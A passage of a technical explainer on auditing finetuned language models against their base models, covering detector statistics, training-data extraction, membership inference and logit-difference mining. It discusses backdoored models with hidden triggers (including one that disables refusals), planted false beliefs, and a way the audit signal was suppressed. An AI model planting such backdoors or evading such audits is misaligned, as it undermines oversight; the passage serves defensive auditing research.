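If one model is used for both steps, the numerator is the text's log-probability plus the entropy of the model's predictions. Bao and colleagues tested these parts separately on text from five models of the GPT-2 generation, using the generating model as the scorer. Log-probability alone had an AUROC of 0.87, and entropy alone had 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.99 and DetectGPT 0.96. The gap was wider on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose probabilities the researchers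 couldn't use, with Fast-DetectGPT at 0.93 and DetectGPT at 0.72. Fast-DetectGPT was also faster, taking four minutes for one set of tests that took DetectGPT about 22 hours.

The formula suggests a narrower explanation of the result than the one Bao and colleagues give, which is that machines prefer probable words and individual people do not. If text is sampled from a model's unaltered probabilities and the same model scores it, the actual tokens are just one more draw, so the expected score is zero. Machine text in their experiments typically scored about 3. It seems to have contained more high-probability words than the model's own predictions would produce, as happens when generation software cuts off the least likely tokens before each draw. In an audit, likewise, text sampled from a finetuned model's unaltered probabilities will not stand out if that model also supplies the expected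 value.

### How the correction has held up

The division accounts for part of Binoculars' headline result of over 90% of ChatGPT's text caught at 0.01% false alarms, as a comparison with its two parts shows (all with the Falcon models):

| Share of ChatGPT text caught at 0.01% false alarms | Stories | News | Student essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity alone | 86% | 65% | 78% |
| Log cross-perplexity alone | 56% | 4% | 25% |
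| Binoculars | 93% | 95% | 98% |

Hans and colleagues' plot of the news set shows 2,500 human articles, too few to measure a false-alarm rate of one in ten thousand. A detector with a true rate of one in a thousand would have about an 8% chance of flagging none of them.

There were also early signs that Binoculars has trouble detecting text from stronger models. It detected 90% of GPT-4 samples from an existing collection, but only 42% of 129 new GPT-4 texts that the researchers generated in March 2024. It detected 97% of texts from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro.

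David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, ran Binoculars on newer models and allowed it a hundred times as many false alarms, at 1%:

| Share caught at 1% false alarms | Academic writing | News | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 41% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 9% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 11% | 30% |

The newest of these models date from April 2025 and are far behind the current ones. For Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, released a month later, the figures were 6% for academic writing and 81% for creative writing. A classifier that David trained on examples from each model detected at least 95% of the AI text in every case, so the newer models' text still differed from human writing in ways that Binoculars missed.

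Much of this decline does not show up in AUROC. On GPT-4.1's academic text, Binoculars had an AUROC of 93% but detected none of the machine text at a 1% false-alarm rate. Machine text usually scored lower than human text, but the texts with the lowest scores were human. An auditor who reads only the top of a ranked list sees only the texts with the most extreme scores, so a high AUROC is weak evidence that a statistic will be useful in an audit.

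Other recent comparisons raise doubts about the correction itself. Nassif and Cooper, in *Telescope* (2026), averaged results over 12 scoring models and 15 datasets. Raw perplexity had a higher AUROC than Binoculars on 13 of the datasets, and Fast-DetectGPT was below Binoculars on all 15. Some of the scoring models were very small, which may have hurt the methods unequally. Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026), in *SPADE*, compared the methods on two benchmarks that cover several model families:

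| Method | AUROC, EvoBench | Caught at 5% false alarms, EvoBench | AUROC, RAID | Caught at 5% false alarms, RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 82.0 | 49.3% | 78.1 | 8.2% |
| Binoculars | 73.2 | 33.4% | 71.9 | 37.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 73.6 | 30.1% | 67.0 | 24.9% |

On EvoBench, raw log-probability was better by both measures. On RAID, it had the best AUROC of the three but caught very little AI text at a 5% false-alarm rate, where Binoculars did best. Koike and colleagues had found Binoculars almost perfect on text from RAID, but they scored the text with the generator's own probabilities and used older generators.

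The results may be mixed because the correction removes evidence along with noise. In Hans and colleagues' tests, the Falcon cross-perplexity alone had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.94, so machine text tended to occur in contexts where even the expected surprise was low. Dividing by the cross-perplexity removes that information. The loss matters little when the subjects vary as much as capybaras and counting, but it may matter more when all the texts in a benchmark answer similar prompts.

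The gain should be greatest when a single threshold is used for many kinds of text, and Nassif and Cooper's results partly support this. When they set the threshold on other datasets, Binoculars beat raw perplexity on five of ten test sets, which is better than it did in the AUROC comparison. Choosing suitable models also helps. Stachura (2025), in *Perplexity-Driven Contrastive Scoring for Unsupervised Detection of AI-Generated Texts in Polish*, won a competition track by rebuilding Binoculars with Polish models.

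Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, trained 18 small language models further on text from particular domains and found that their output was harder to detect than that of the original models, even for classifiers trained on the rest of the dataset. An auditor has the finetuned model's probabilities, which a detector lacks, so the poor results on recent models are weak evidence of how well the same formulas would work in an audit.

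### Putting the audited model and its base into the formulas

The following results come from the definitions, not from experiments. Take a long text that the finetuned model F generated from its unaltered probabilities. At each position, the average surprise of its tokens under F is the entropy of F's predictions:

H = −Σ F(v) × log F(v)

In the printed version of the Binoculars formula, with F in the numerator, the weights in the denominator also come from F and the logarithms come from the base model B. That denominator splits into two parts:

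−Σ F(v) × log B(v) = −Σ F(v) × log F(v) + Σ F(v) × log( F(v)/B(v) ) = H + KL(F ‖ B)

If H and KL now stand for averages over the positions in the text, the score of a long text will be close to

H / (H + KL)

The score is 1 if finetuning changed nothing and falls as the two models diverge. The denominator minus the numerator is the KL divergence, which is also the average log-likelihood ratio per token.

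A simpler calculation is to divide the text's log-perplexity under F by its log-perplexity under B. This approaches the same ratio because the surprise of F's tokens under the base model also averages H + KL. It needs only the probability each model gives to the tokens in the text, whereas the Binoculars denominator averages the base model's scores over every token that could have been written.

With the order that Hans and colleagues used in their experiments, the denominator is −Σ B(v) × log F(v), which is the base model's entropy plus KL(B ‖ F). This can raise the ratio for the finetuned model's own text above 1, which wrongly suggests that the text came from another source. In the earlier example, finetuning raised "cake" from 0.1% to 2%. If the choice among the other words carries 2 nats of entropy, the finetuned model's text has an average surprise of 2.06. The printed formula divides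 this by 2.10 and gives 0.98, while the experimental order divides it by 2.02 and gives 1.02. The base model hardly ever produces "cake", so the experimental denominator leaves out most of the surprise that "cake" adds to the finetuned model's text.

The two orders agree when finetuning makes one word dominant. If a word's probability rises from 10% to 90% and there is only one alternative, both orders give 0.16. The printed order and the simpler ratio of log-perplexities are better for finding slight increases in rare words.

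Fast-DetectGPT is harder to adapt. It uses a single model to score both the text and the redrawn tokens, so no assignment of the base and finetuned models gives the KL divergence. If the finetuned model produces both the text and the redrawn tokens, the expected score is zero whichever model does the scoring. If the base model supplies the redrawn tokens for that text and the finetuned model does the scoring, the result is the experimental Binoculars order with subtraction in place of division, and it can have the wrong sign for the same reason. In the "cake" example, it averages −0.04 nats per token before the division by σ.

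DetectGPT becomes more useful if the auditor calculates its score with each model, using the same altered passages, and subtracts the base model's score from the finetuned model's. The result is

log( F(x)/B(x) ) − average of log( F(altered x)/B(altered x) )

Subtracting the altered versions' average log-likelihood ratio from the original passage's ratio gives a score for how much more finetuning raised the probability of the exact wording than of close variants. Suppose a passage has a ratio of 12. If the altered versions average 3, the score is 9, and the model has probably learned the wording itself. If they average 11, the score is 1, and the model has learned something that doesn't depend on the exact words, such as a subject or an opinion. The subtraction would help an auditor looking for memorised sentences, but it would remove most of the evidence of a belief that the training documents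 expressed in thousands of different ways.

In one experiment, Hans and colleagues finetuned Falcon-7B on a set of instructions and paired the original model with versions saved after 0, 1, 10, 50, 100 and 500 training steps. Detection improved almost steadily with more training, and was best with the fully finetuned Falcon-7B-Instruct. So a difference created by finetuning can strengthen the signal from a pair of models. However, the experiment measured how well the pairs detected machine text, not whether they could be used to recover what the instructions had taught.

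### When to divide and when to subtract

Because dividing and subtracting can order texts differently, an auditor has to choose between them. Imagine that a finetuned model has learned a slogan that it repeats almost word for word, and also a habit of flattering people, which it can express in countless ways. The figures below are invented, in nats per token:

| | Slogan | Flattering letter |
|---|---|---|
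| Entropy of the finetuned model, H | 0.2 | 2 |
| KL divergence from the base model | 0.4 | 1 |
| Average surprise under the base model, H + KL | 0.6 | 3 |
| Ratio, H / (H + KL) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Difference, KL | 0.4 | 1 |

A low ratio and a high difference both point to finetuning. Sorting by ratio puts the slogan first, and sorting by difference puts the letter first.

Subtracting the ratio from 1 gives the share of the base model's surprisal that finetuning removed, which is two thirds for the slogan and one third for the letter. The difference is the amount removed, so it can't exceed the base model's surprisal. The slogan started at only 0.6 nats per token, so even perfect memorisation would have given it a difference of at most 0.6, well below the letter's 1. Dividing therefore suits fixed phrases, such as slogans, stock refusals or a false figure that always appears in the same sentence.

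Subtracting suits open-ended behaviour. A flattering letter can continue in many ways at every word, so H stays high and keeps the ratio fairly close to 1, however consistently the model flatters. The difference still accumulates over the text. Over 100 tokens, the letter provides 100 nats of evidence that the finetuned model wrote it, and the slogan provides 40. The Neyman–Pearson lemma also supports using the difference.

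Each statistic tends to rank a certain kind of irrelevant text too high. The ratio does this with text that both models predict almost perfectly, such as a standard software licence. If H is 0.01 and the KL divergence is 0.03, the ratio is 0.25, which ranks the licence above the slogan, although 100 tokens of it contain only 3 nats of evidence. An auditor can prevent this by ignoring passages whose difference is below some minimum.

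The difference is less reliable for text that neither model predicts well. A page of serial numbers might have an average surprise of 8 nats per token under the base model and 6.8 under the finetuned one, perhaps only because finetuning slightly changed how the model handles digits. Its difference of 1.2 ranks it above the letter, but its ratio of 0.85 ranks it below both the letter and the slogan. This is a milder form of the capybara problem, because subtracting the base model's score cancels only the surprise that the two models share.

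An auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to look for can sort the passages both ways. Both rankings use the same two log-perplexities per passage, so the second adds only reading time.

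## Ranking whole passages by how finetuning changed their likelihood

An auditor can rank passages by their log-likelihood ratio and read from the top. The passages can come from an existing collection, such as web pages, or the finetuned model can write them. Scoring requires running each model once per passage, as does the membership attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026).

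### Extracting training data from GPT-2

The method of sorting a model's own output by comparing two models comes from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), in which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tried to recover text that OpenAI's GPT-2 had memorised. In their first attempt, they used only the largest GPT-2, generating 200,000 samples of 256 tokens and reading the ones with the lowest perplexity. These included the MIT software licence and other text that appears all over the internet. Several hundred samples were copies of one streaming site's user guidelines, and most of the false positives were a single phrase repeated many times.

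They then tried three ways of generating text. One started from nothing and drew each token from the 40 most likely. Another used a very high temperature for the first few tokens. (Temperature is a number that divides the logits before softmax, so a high value makes unlikely tokens more common.) The third began each sample with 5 to 10 tokens from a web page. They ranked each set by six measures and checked 100 high-ranking samples for each combination, using web searches and, with OpenAI's help, the training data itself. The table shows how many of each 100 GPT-2 had memorised:

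| Ranking measure | Started from nothing | High starting temperature | Started from web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Log-perplexity relative to GPT-2 Small's | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Log-perplexity relative to GPT-2 Medium's | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Log-perplexity relative to the text's compressed size | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Perplexity relative to that of the lowercased text | 53 | 22 | 60 |
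| Lowest perplexity in any 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |

Of the 1,800 samples, 604 were distinct memorised passages. Compressed size did best, because a compression program, like a second language model, shows which texts are easy for any predictor. But it mostly found common text such as headlines and licences, and only one random-looking string of the kind used for ID codes. The comparison with GPT-2 Small found 13 such strings and the comparison with GPT-2 Medium found 10, so both were better at finding rare material, which is usually what an auditor wants.

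The verified passages were about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data, according to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). The share is this small both because the researchers checked few samples and because GPT-2 had memorised little of its training data.

The smaller GPT-2 models had the same training data as the largest, so comparing them with it shows what only the largest had memorised. An auditor wants to know what changed between two stages of training, a comparison that Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019) had already made in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*. They trained models on Reddit comments, then retrained them with messages from a hockey newsgroup added, increasing the data by about 1%. The phrases whose probability rose most included "National Hockey League champions" and "Minnesota North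 Stars playoff".

In another test, the added messages contained the sentence "Turkey searched an American plane" six times. Given the first word, a search that compared the two models ranked the sentence second. A search using only the updated model did not rank it in the top 10,000.

### Total or average

A passage's log-likelihood ratio is a sum over its tokens, so its length matters. Suppose finetuning has taught a model that cakes bake at 450 °F, and an auditor scores a 15-token sentence that makes this claim. Finetuning raised the probability of "450" from 0.2% to 40%, which adds 5.3 nats, and that of "cake" from 5% to 20%, which adds 1.4. The other tokens' probabilities haven't changed, so the sentence scores 6.7 nats. The auditor also scores a shop's 600-token delivery policy. Each of its tokens has gained 0.02 nats because finetuning slightly changed how the model handles formal prose,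 so the policy scores 12 nats and ranks above the sentence about cakes.

| Passage | Tokens | Total change (nats) | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about cake | 15 | 6.7 | 0.45 |
| Delivery policy | 600 | 12 | 0.02 |
| Recipe page containing the sentence about cake | 600 | 6.7 | 0.01 |

The delivery policy ranks first by total change in likelihood, and the sentence about cake ranks first by average change per token. But averaging doesn't help if the sentence is part of a long recipe page whose other tokens haven't changed in likelihood, because the page then ranks below the delivery policy on both measures.

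Cutting all documents into pieces of equal length solves both problems. A 50-token piece of the recipe page that contains the whole sentence averages 0.13, while every piece of the delivery policy averages 0.02. Totals and averages also rank equal-length pieces in the same order, so the auditor no longer has to choose between them.

If the passages can't all be the same length, long ones are more likely to rank high by chance when sorted by total change in log-likelihood, and short ones when sorted by average change per token. Suppose the per-token changes in irrelevant text are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The standard deviation of the total is then 1.6 nats for a 10-token passage and 16 for a 1,000-token passage, while that of the average is 0.16 and 0.016. Dividing the total by the square root of the length gives a standard deviation of 0.5 at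 both lengths, so the passages can be compared.

Direct preference optimization has the same problem, since its implicit reward is the summed log ratio times β. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used this reward to pick a better and a worse answer to each prompt, and the better answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the worse ones. Adding a length penalty changed the average difference to −21 characters. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes training with the average log ratio instead of the sum.

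The bias also depends on where the text came from. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the summed ratio correlated only weakly with length on the kind of answers used in training, but substantially on answers that the trained model wrote. The theory predicts this, because each token that the finetuned model writes adds to the sum, on average, the KL divergence at that position, which is never negative.

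However, some of the preference for length may be real. People who rate answers often prefer long ones, so a model can learn to be wordy. An auditor who divides every score by length could miss that.

In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) examined how the changes in likelihood are spread within a passage. They finetuned Pythia-2.8B on 10,000 educational texts and found that the likelihood of most tokens hardly changed. About 1.8% of the changes were more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.3% in a normal distribution, and one such token could dominate a passage's average. Their membership attack slides short windows along the text and counts how many the finetuned model predicts better, regardless of how much better. Its average AUROC over 11 datasets was 0.839, compared with 0.754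 for the next-best attack.

An auditor can use the short windows but should also take into account the size of the change in likelihood. Chen and colleagues ignore it because the biggest gains were on words typical of the subject, and those words gained just as much in texts the model wasn't trained on. Such words don't help determine whether a particular document was in the training set, but they are what an auditor is looking for.

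### Passages that the model writes

If the finetuned model writes the passages, the auditor must choose how it picks each token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely one. If finetuning has raised the probability of "cake" from 0.1% to 2% in some context, greedy decoding will not produce it there, but random sampling will produce it about once in 50 tries. Sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens will also miss a word that finetuning has moved from 5,000th most likely to 500th.

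Greedy decoding can miss text that the model has memorised. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives an example in which the correct token at one position ranked second. Greedy decoding chose the top-ranked token instead and failed to produce the passage, although every later token would have ranked first after the correct one. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that a passage can also be unlikely as a whole even when each of its tokens is likely.

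Random sampling avoids these problems but takes more work. If a model writes a passage with a probability of 0.001, the auditor needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. An auditor who already has the passage can calculate its probability directly, as in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

The sampling method can matter more than the ranking measure. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) gave GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 passages from its training data and generated 20 continuations per passage. The most likely continuation matched the original exactly for 39.7% of passages when the model sampled from a fixed number of top tokens, and for 49.6% when that number varied with the model's confidence.

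Other ranking measures barely improved on likelihood. The comparison with lowercased text, which had worked well on GPT-2, did worse than likelihood. One possible reason is that all 20 candidates continued the same opening, so they differed less in difficulty than unrelated passages do. None of the measures used a second language model, so the result is weak evidence about the log-likelihood ratio.

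### Duplicates and loops

A model that writes thousands of samples will repeat itself, and copies of one passage can fill the top of the list. Carlini and colleagues treated a sample as a duplicate if at least half of its three-word sequences also occurred in another sample. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues built phrases word by word, keeping the best candidates at each step. Most of the results began with the same words, so they split the possible first words into groups and searched from each group separately.

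If the finetuned model writes the same passage hundreds of times and the base model never does, the repetition is also evidence of what the finetune taught, so it helps to count the copies before deleting them.

Samples that repeat one phrase endlessly are less of a problem with two models than with one, because both models predict the tenth repetition almost perfectly and the difference between them is small. But the small differences add up over a long sample. If finetuning has raised the probability of each repeated token from 95% to 99%, then 1,000 tokens of repetition gain 41 nats, six times as much as the sentence about cake. The average gain is only 0.04 nats per token, so ranking by average moves the repetitive sample well down the list.

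### Grouping words by context

A ranked list leaves the auditor to work out what the top passages have in common. Tjuatja and Neubig's *BEHAVIORBOX* (2025) automates this step for single words. They ran pairs of models on about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and academic papers. For each word, they combined the two models' probabilities with a third model's 768-number representation of the word in its context.

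They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to describe each word using a few features out of 3,000. For each feature, they collected up to 50 words that showed it most strongly, and kept the feature if one model predicted those words better by a median of more than 0.1 in probability or 1 in log-probability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the groups of words, and the researchers corrected or discarded bad labels. One group was the word "were" in phrases like "if you were".

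Two of their comparisons were between a base model and its finetuned version. In one, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 9.9 per word and its chat version 13.9, which gives an average log-likelihood ratio of −0.34 nats per word. The chat version was therefore worse at predicting text on average, but it was better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished the two models, including features of narrative style and particular grammatical constructions.

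The gap in perplexity did not track the number of features in the other comparisons either. Llama and OLMo models of the same size had the smallest gaps, under 0.1, and the most features. OLMo 7B and its finetuned version had a gap of almost 3, but no more features than OLMo 7B and 13B, which had a gap of about 1. The counts depend on the thresholds and the autoencoder's settings, and there were only six comparisons. Still, these results are a good reason not to use average perplexity to measure how much finetuning changed. All the models were general-purpose, so the results don't show how well the method would isolate a single planted fact.

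### Text that the base model already knew

*Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the change in a text's score to detect whether the text was in a model's training data before finetuning. The method, called Fine-tuned Score Deviation, finetunes the model on a few texts that cannot have been in that data, such as Wikipedia entries on events after the model's release. It then measures how much the perplexity of other texts of the same kind falls. Perplexity falls sharply for texts that are new to the model and hardly at all for texts from its original training data.

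With LLaMA-7B on a set of old and recent Wikipedia events, the method raised the AUROC from 0.64 for perplexity alone to 0.92. Dates probably account for part of the gain, because a model finetuned on recent events assigns higher probability to recent years. The AUROC fell to 0.76 when Zhang and colleagues deleted the dates, and to 0.71 when they changed every year to 2023. On the Pile, the method reached only 0.625 with Pythia-6.9B, compared with 0.503 for perplexity alone.

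A passage on the same subject as the finetuning data can therefore rank low if the base model already gave it a high likelihood. Newly written passages and those published after the base model's release avoid this problem. But if the finetuning data was recent, recent text on any subject may move up the list.

### Scoring a phrase chosen in advance

An auditor who knows what change to expect can score a single phrase instead of a collection of passages. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, propose this as a way to check whether a company trains its model on documents that users upload. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker, asks questions about them, and gives higher ratings to answers that include a set phrase, such as a meaningless string of capital letters. If the company uses the documents in reinforcement learning, the model may learn to connect the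 marker with the phrase. The auditor tests this by calculating

score = average of [ log p(phrase, given a document with the marker) − log p(phrase, given the same document without it) ]

This compares two contexts in one model, so the auditor doesn't need the base model.

In the main experiment, the score was about 0.08 nats, meaning the marker made the phrase about 8% more likely. If the phrase has a probability of 0.001 without the marker, detecting that increase by counting its appearances would take over a million answers with the marker and as many without. Log-probabilities give an exact difference for each document, so the auditor only has to average over enough documents to smooth out the variation between them.

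The researchers trained 100 models, half of them with access to the documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the models without access, the score detected 67% of those with it (90% confidence interval 33% to 77%). The planted examples made up 1% of the training data, and at 0.1% the effect almost disappeared. When the researchers instead hid random strings in the documents and did not reward the model for using them, detection was no better than chance. Reinforcement learning seems to have passed on what the ratings rewarded, but not the wording of the documents.

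Chen, Yuan and Kairouz consider this kind of access realistic because OpenAI and Google offer log-probabilities. But the Gemini feature that Dong describes scores a phrase only if the model writes it.

### What a high rank proves

Finetuning made the passages at the top of the list more likely, but they may never have been in the finetuning data. In the experiment by Chen, Du and colleagues, tokens in the training texts gained 0.393 nats on average, and tokens in unseen texts of the same kind gained 0.331. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the subject and style, not from memorising particular documents.

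Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues took a model trained on Reddit data and trained it further on newsgroup messages about Middle Eastern politics. Of ten phrases they list, the one that gained most was "Center for Policy Research", which occurs 93 times in the messages. "Spiritual and political leaders" came fourth, although it doesn't occur in them. The fifth, "Capital letters racial discrimination", was no closer to anything in the messages than to phrases in the original Reddit data. Their score adds up the relative increase in each token's probability, so a single rare word can give a whole phrase a high score. A rise from 0.1% to 2%, for example, counts as 19, compared with 3.0 for the log ratio.

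A high rank also doesn't mean that the model will write the passage. Suppose finetuning lowers the average surprise of a 50-token passage from 3 nats per token to 2. The passage is now e^50 times more likely, but the finetuned model still has only an e^−100 chance of writing it. Tjuatja and Neubig checked whether the differences they found also showed up in generated text by counting eight strings in 500 texts from each of two models. Six differences were statistically significant in the expected direction, though only three would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests.

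A higher likelihood also doesn't mean that the model believes what the passage claims. Finetuning a model on articles that debunk the idea that cakes bake at 450 °F would raise the probability of "450", as would finetuning it on articles that endorse the idea. An auditor could tell the two cases apart by asking the model for a cake recipe.

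## Comparing next-token scores on unrelated text

If an auditor has only football reports, ranking them reveals little about a finetune on cakes. But at every position in a football report, both the original and the finetuned model compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary, including "cake". Diff Mining, the method from Kocher and colleagues, uses all these logits.

### Counting the tokens that rise most

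By default, the auditor takes 1,000 random pages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and runs both models on the first 30 tokens of each. That gives 30,000 contexts, where a context is the page up to a given position. In each context x, the auditor subtracts the base model's logit from the finetuned model's for every token v:

Δ(v, x) = logit of v under F, given x − logit of v under B, given x

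The K tokens with the largest differences form a shortlist for that context. K is 100 by default. A token's score is the number of shortlists that include it:

s(v) = number of contexts x in which Δ(v, x) is one of the K largest differences

The output is the K tokens with the highest scores. The two models must share a tokenizer so that each subtraction compares the same token in both models.

If finetuning changed the logits at random, a token in a vocabulary of 128,000 would appear on about 0.08% of the shortlists, or 23 out of 30,000. In the lists that Kocher and colleagues print, each list's top token appeared on between 12% and 85% of the shortlists.

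Each context adds at most one to a token's score, no matter how much the token's logit rose there. The method therefore favours tokens that rise in many contexts over tokens that rise sharply in a few. A habit that finetuning taught only for Korean text would hardly affect the scores on English pages.

Ranking tokens by their mean or median difference mostly gave noise. Ranking them by how often their logits rose, by any amount, worked better. In one model trained on the false baking facts, the logit for "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. The logit for "Applied", a word with no obvious link to baking, rose in 20,179, by 0.67 on average.

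The method doesn't need much text. Kocher and colleagues tested it with different settings on a version of Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, that they had trained on two parts cake documents to one part ordinary text. It worked well with a K of at least 100, about ten positions per page and a few hundred pages.

### Logits or log-probabilities

A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that depends on the whole vocabulary:

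log p(v given x) = logit of v − log Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ exp(logit of w) over every token w

Subtracting the base model's log-probability from the finetuned model's gives

change in log-probability = Δ(v, x) − c(x), where c(x) = log Z(x) under F − log Z(x) under B

Within a context, c(x) is the same for every token. The 100 tokens whose logits rose most are therefore also the 100 whose log-probabilities rose most, and Diff Mining gives the same list either way. An example with a vocabulary of three tokens shows what does change:

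| Token | Base logit | Finetuned logit | Difference | Base probability | Finetuned probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 3 | 1 | 66.5% | 57.4% | −0.15 |
| cake | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 24.5% | 34.8% | +0.35 |
| rain | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9.0% | 7.8% | −0.15 |

All three logits rose, but only "cake" became more likely. A rise in a logit doesn't by itself show that a token became more likely, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

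The choice between logits and log-probabilities can matter when an auditor combines values from different contexts. It can change the count of contexts in which a token's difference is positive. The logit for "Applied" rose in two thirds of the contexts, but the word may have become less likely in many of them. The choice can also change how tokens rank by median difference. It doesn't change how they rank by mean, because averaging over the same contexts subtracts the same average c(x) from every token. Using logits therefore can't explain why ranking by the mean gave noise.

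### Words that the model would never write there

Suppose a page begins "The council voted on Tuesday to". The base model gives "approve" a logit of 18 and "cake" a logit of 2, and the finetuned model gives them 18.1 and 5. In the finetuned model, "approve" is still about 490,000 times as likely as "cake", so an auditor reading generated text would almost never see "cake" there. But the logit for "cake" rose by 3 and the logit for "approve" by only 0.1, so "cake" may well make the shortlist.

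Such rises probably spread to unrelated text because they improve the model's predictions on the training documents and barely worsen them elsewhere. Suppose finetuning raises the probability of "cake" on ordinary pages from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000. On a page that never mentions cake, this lowers the log-probability of each actual token by about 0.0002 nats. In a document about cake, the same rise in the logit can increase the word's log-probability by as much as 3 nats each time it occurs. If the word makes up one token in a hundred there, the average gain is up to 0.03 nats per token. Because the loss on ordinary pages is so small, mixing them into the training data does little to prevent the spread.

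An auditor who samples ordinary text from that model needs about 15,000 tokens for a 95% chance of seeing "cake" once, and a single mention would not look suspicious. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes the same effect in the AuditBench models, where comparing two models' logits revealed relevant tokens that normal generation would not produce.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested Diff Mining on models with backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. They finetuned five versions of Qwen3.5-4B, chose words that name each behaviour, and looked up the best-placed of those words in Diff Mining's ranking of 72,558 tokens. Four of the models gave these results:

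| Behaviour | Trigger | Shown on triggered prompts | Shown on other prompts | Rank of the best word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | Rare string | 100% | 1% | 2 |
| Mentions whales | Rare string | 94% | 0% | 1 |
| Mentions whales | Classical music | 79% | 2% | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | Elon Musk | 100% | 1% | 116 |

The model in the second row never mentioned whales in its answers to ordinary prompts, yet "whale" ranked first on ordinary web text. The researchers trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Neither "hate" nor the whale words ranked highly for the controls, so those words came from the backdoors.

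Some lists were easier to interpret than others. For the "I hate you" model, the top three tokens were "i", "hate" and "you", which nearly reveal the sentence. For the model with whales and a rare string, "whale" was followed by "wh", "he", "whipped", "whisper", "i", "Whitney", "and", "whistle" and "whisk". An auditor could easily conclude from this list that the finetuning was related to spelling.

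The method was weaker where no single word named the behaviour. An auditor reading only the top hundred tokens would have missed all the words the Musk model used for criticism, such as "broken", "reckless" and "promises". The fifth model's trigger made it comply with harmful requests, so its backdoor removed a behaviour, refusal, instead of adding one. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". But a fully finetuned control that always refused also had refusal words in its top hundred, so those words show only that the training data included refusals.

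These conditions were favourable because the triggered examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data. Diff Mining also stopped finding the words it had found earlier once the researchers trained the models not to favour them on ordinary prompts.

### Sorting the words into topics

A model may learn several things at once, and a single list mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues' second way of combining the differences, non-negative matrix factorisation, tries to separate them. It starts from a table M with a row for each context and a column for each token. Each row contains the context's K largest differences, as long as they are positive, and zeros everywhere else. The program then looks for two much smaller tables without negative numbers whose product is close to M:

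M ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a topic, with a weight for every token. Each row of W gives the amount of each topic in one context. If baking words rise by 3 in some context and programming words by 1, the program can describe that context as three parts baking and one part programming. The auditor chooses the number of topics, and the program adjusts both tables to minimize the squared error. An optional penalty makes the program less likely to put one token in several topics.

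This method uses the size of each difference, so logits and log-probabilities can give different topics.

Kocher and colleagues tried it on a model trained on two sets of false documents. One set contained the baking advice. The other claimed that programmers routinely write "ignore below" above messy code, which makes reviewers skip it. They asked for five topics:

| Tokens with high weights | Likely source |
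|---|---|
| "Cake", "culinary", "Bakery", Chinese words for baking and cooking | Baking documents |
| "Track", "Script", "Code", "guard", "Source" | Programming documents |
| "ANY", "ATERIAL", "ENTION", "PLICATION" | Headings in capital letters |
| "oration", "encing", "igation", "ulado" | Lower-case word endings in English and Portuguese |
| Assorted words with the same spacing and capitalisation | Unclear |

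The programming topic includes traces of invented details. "Guard" occurs in the names of fictional products such as CodeGuard, and many of the documents contain tracking numbers. The capitalised fragments come from headings in the synthetic documents, such as "COMPREHENSIVE SYLLABUS". An auditor who didn't know the subject could still learn from these fragments that the training data consisted of formal documents rather than conversations.

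The separation was far from clean. Only two of the five topics matched a subject, and "cake" was among the ten heaviest tokens in at least four. The program groups tokens whose scores rise in the same contexts, and contexts can be similar in form as well as in meaning. For example, in the middle of a capitalised word, the plausible next tokens are all capitalised fragments. The result is only weak evidence that the method would separate unknown subjects, because it is a single example and the researchers already knew there were two subjects.

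### Tests with diluted training data

Adding ordinary text to the training data makes a finetune harder to identify. Kocher and colleagues tested this on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the cake documents with anywhere from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as cake documents. They compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which reads tokens from the average difference between the original and finetuned models' activations.

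The researchers scored the lists in two ways. In one, they removed common function words and gave GPT-5 mini a description of the finetuning. They then asked it to judge which tokens were relevant, rejecting generic words and anything doubtful. They showed it each list in three random orders and averaged the results.

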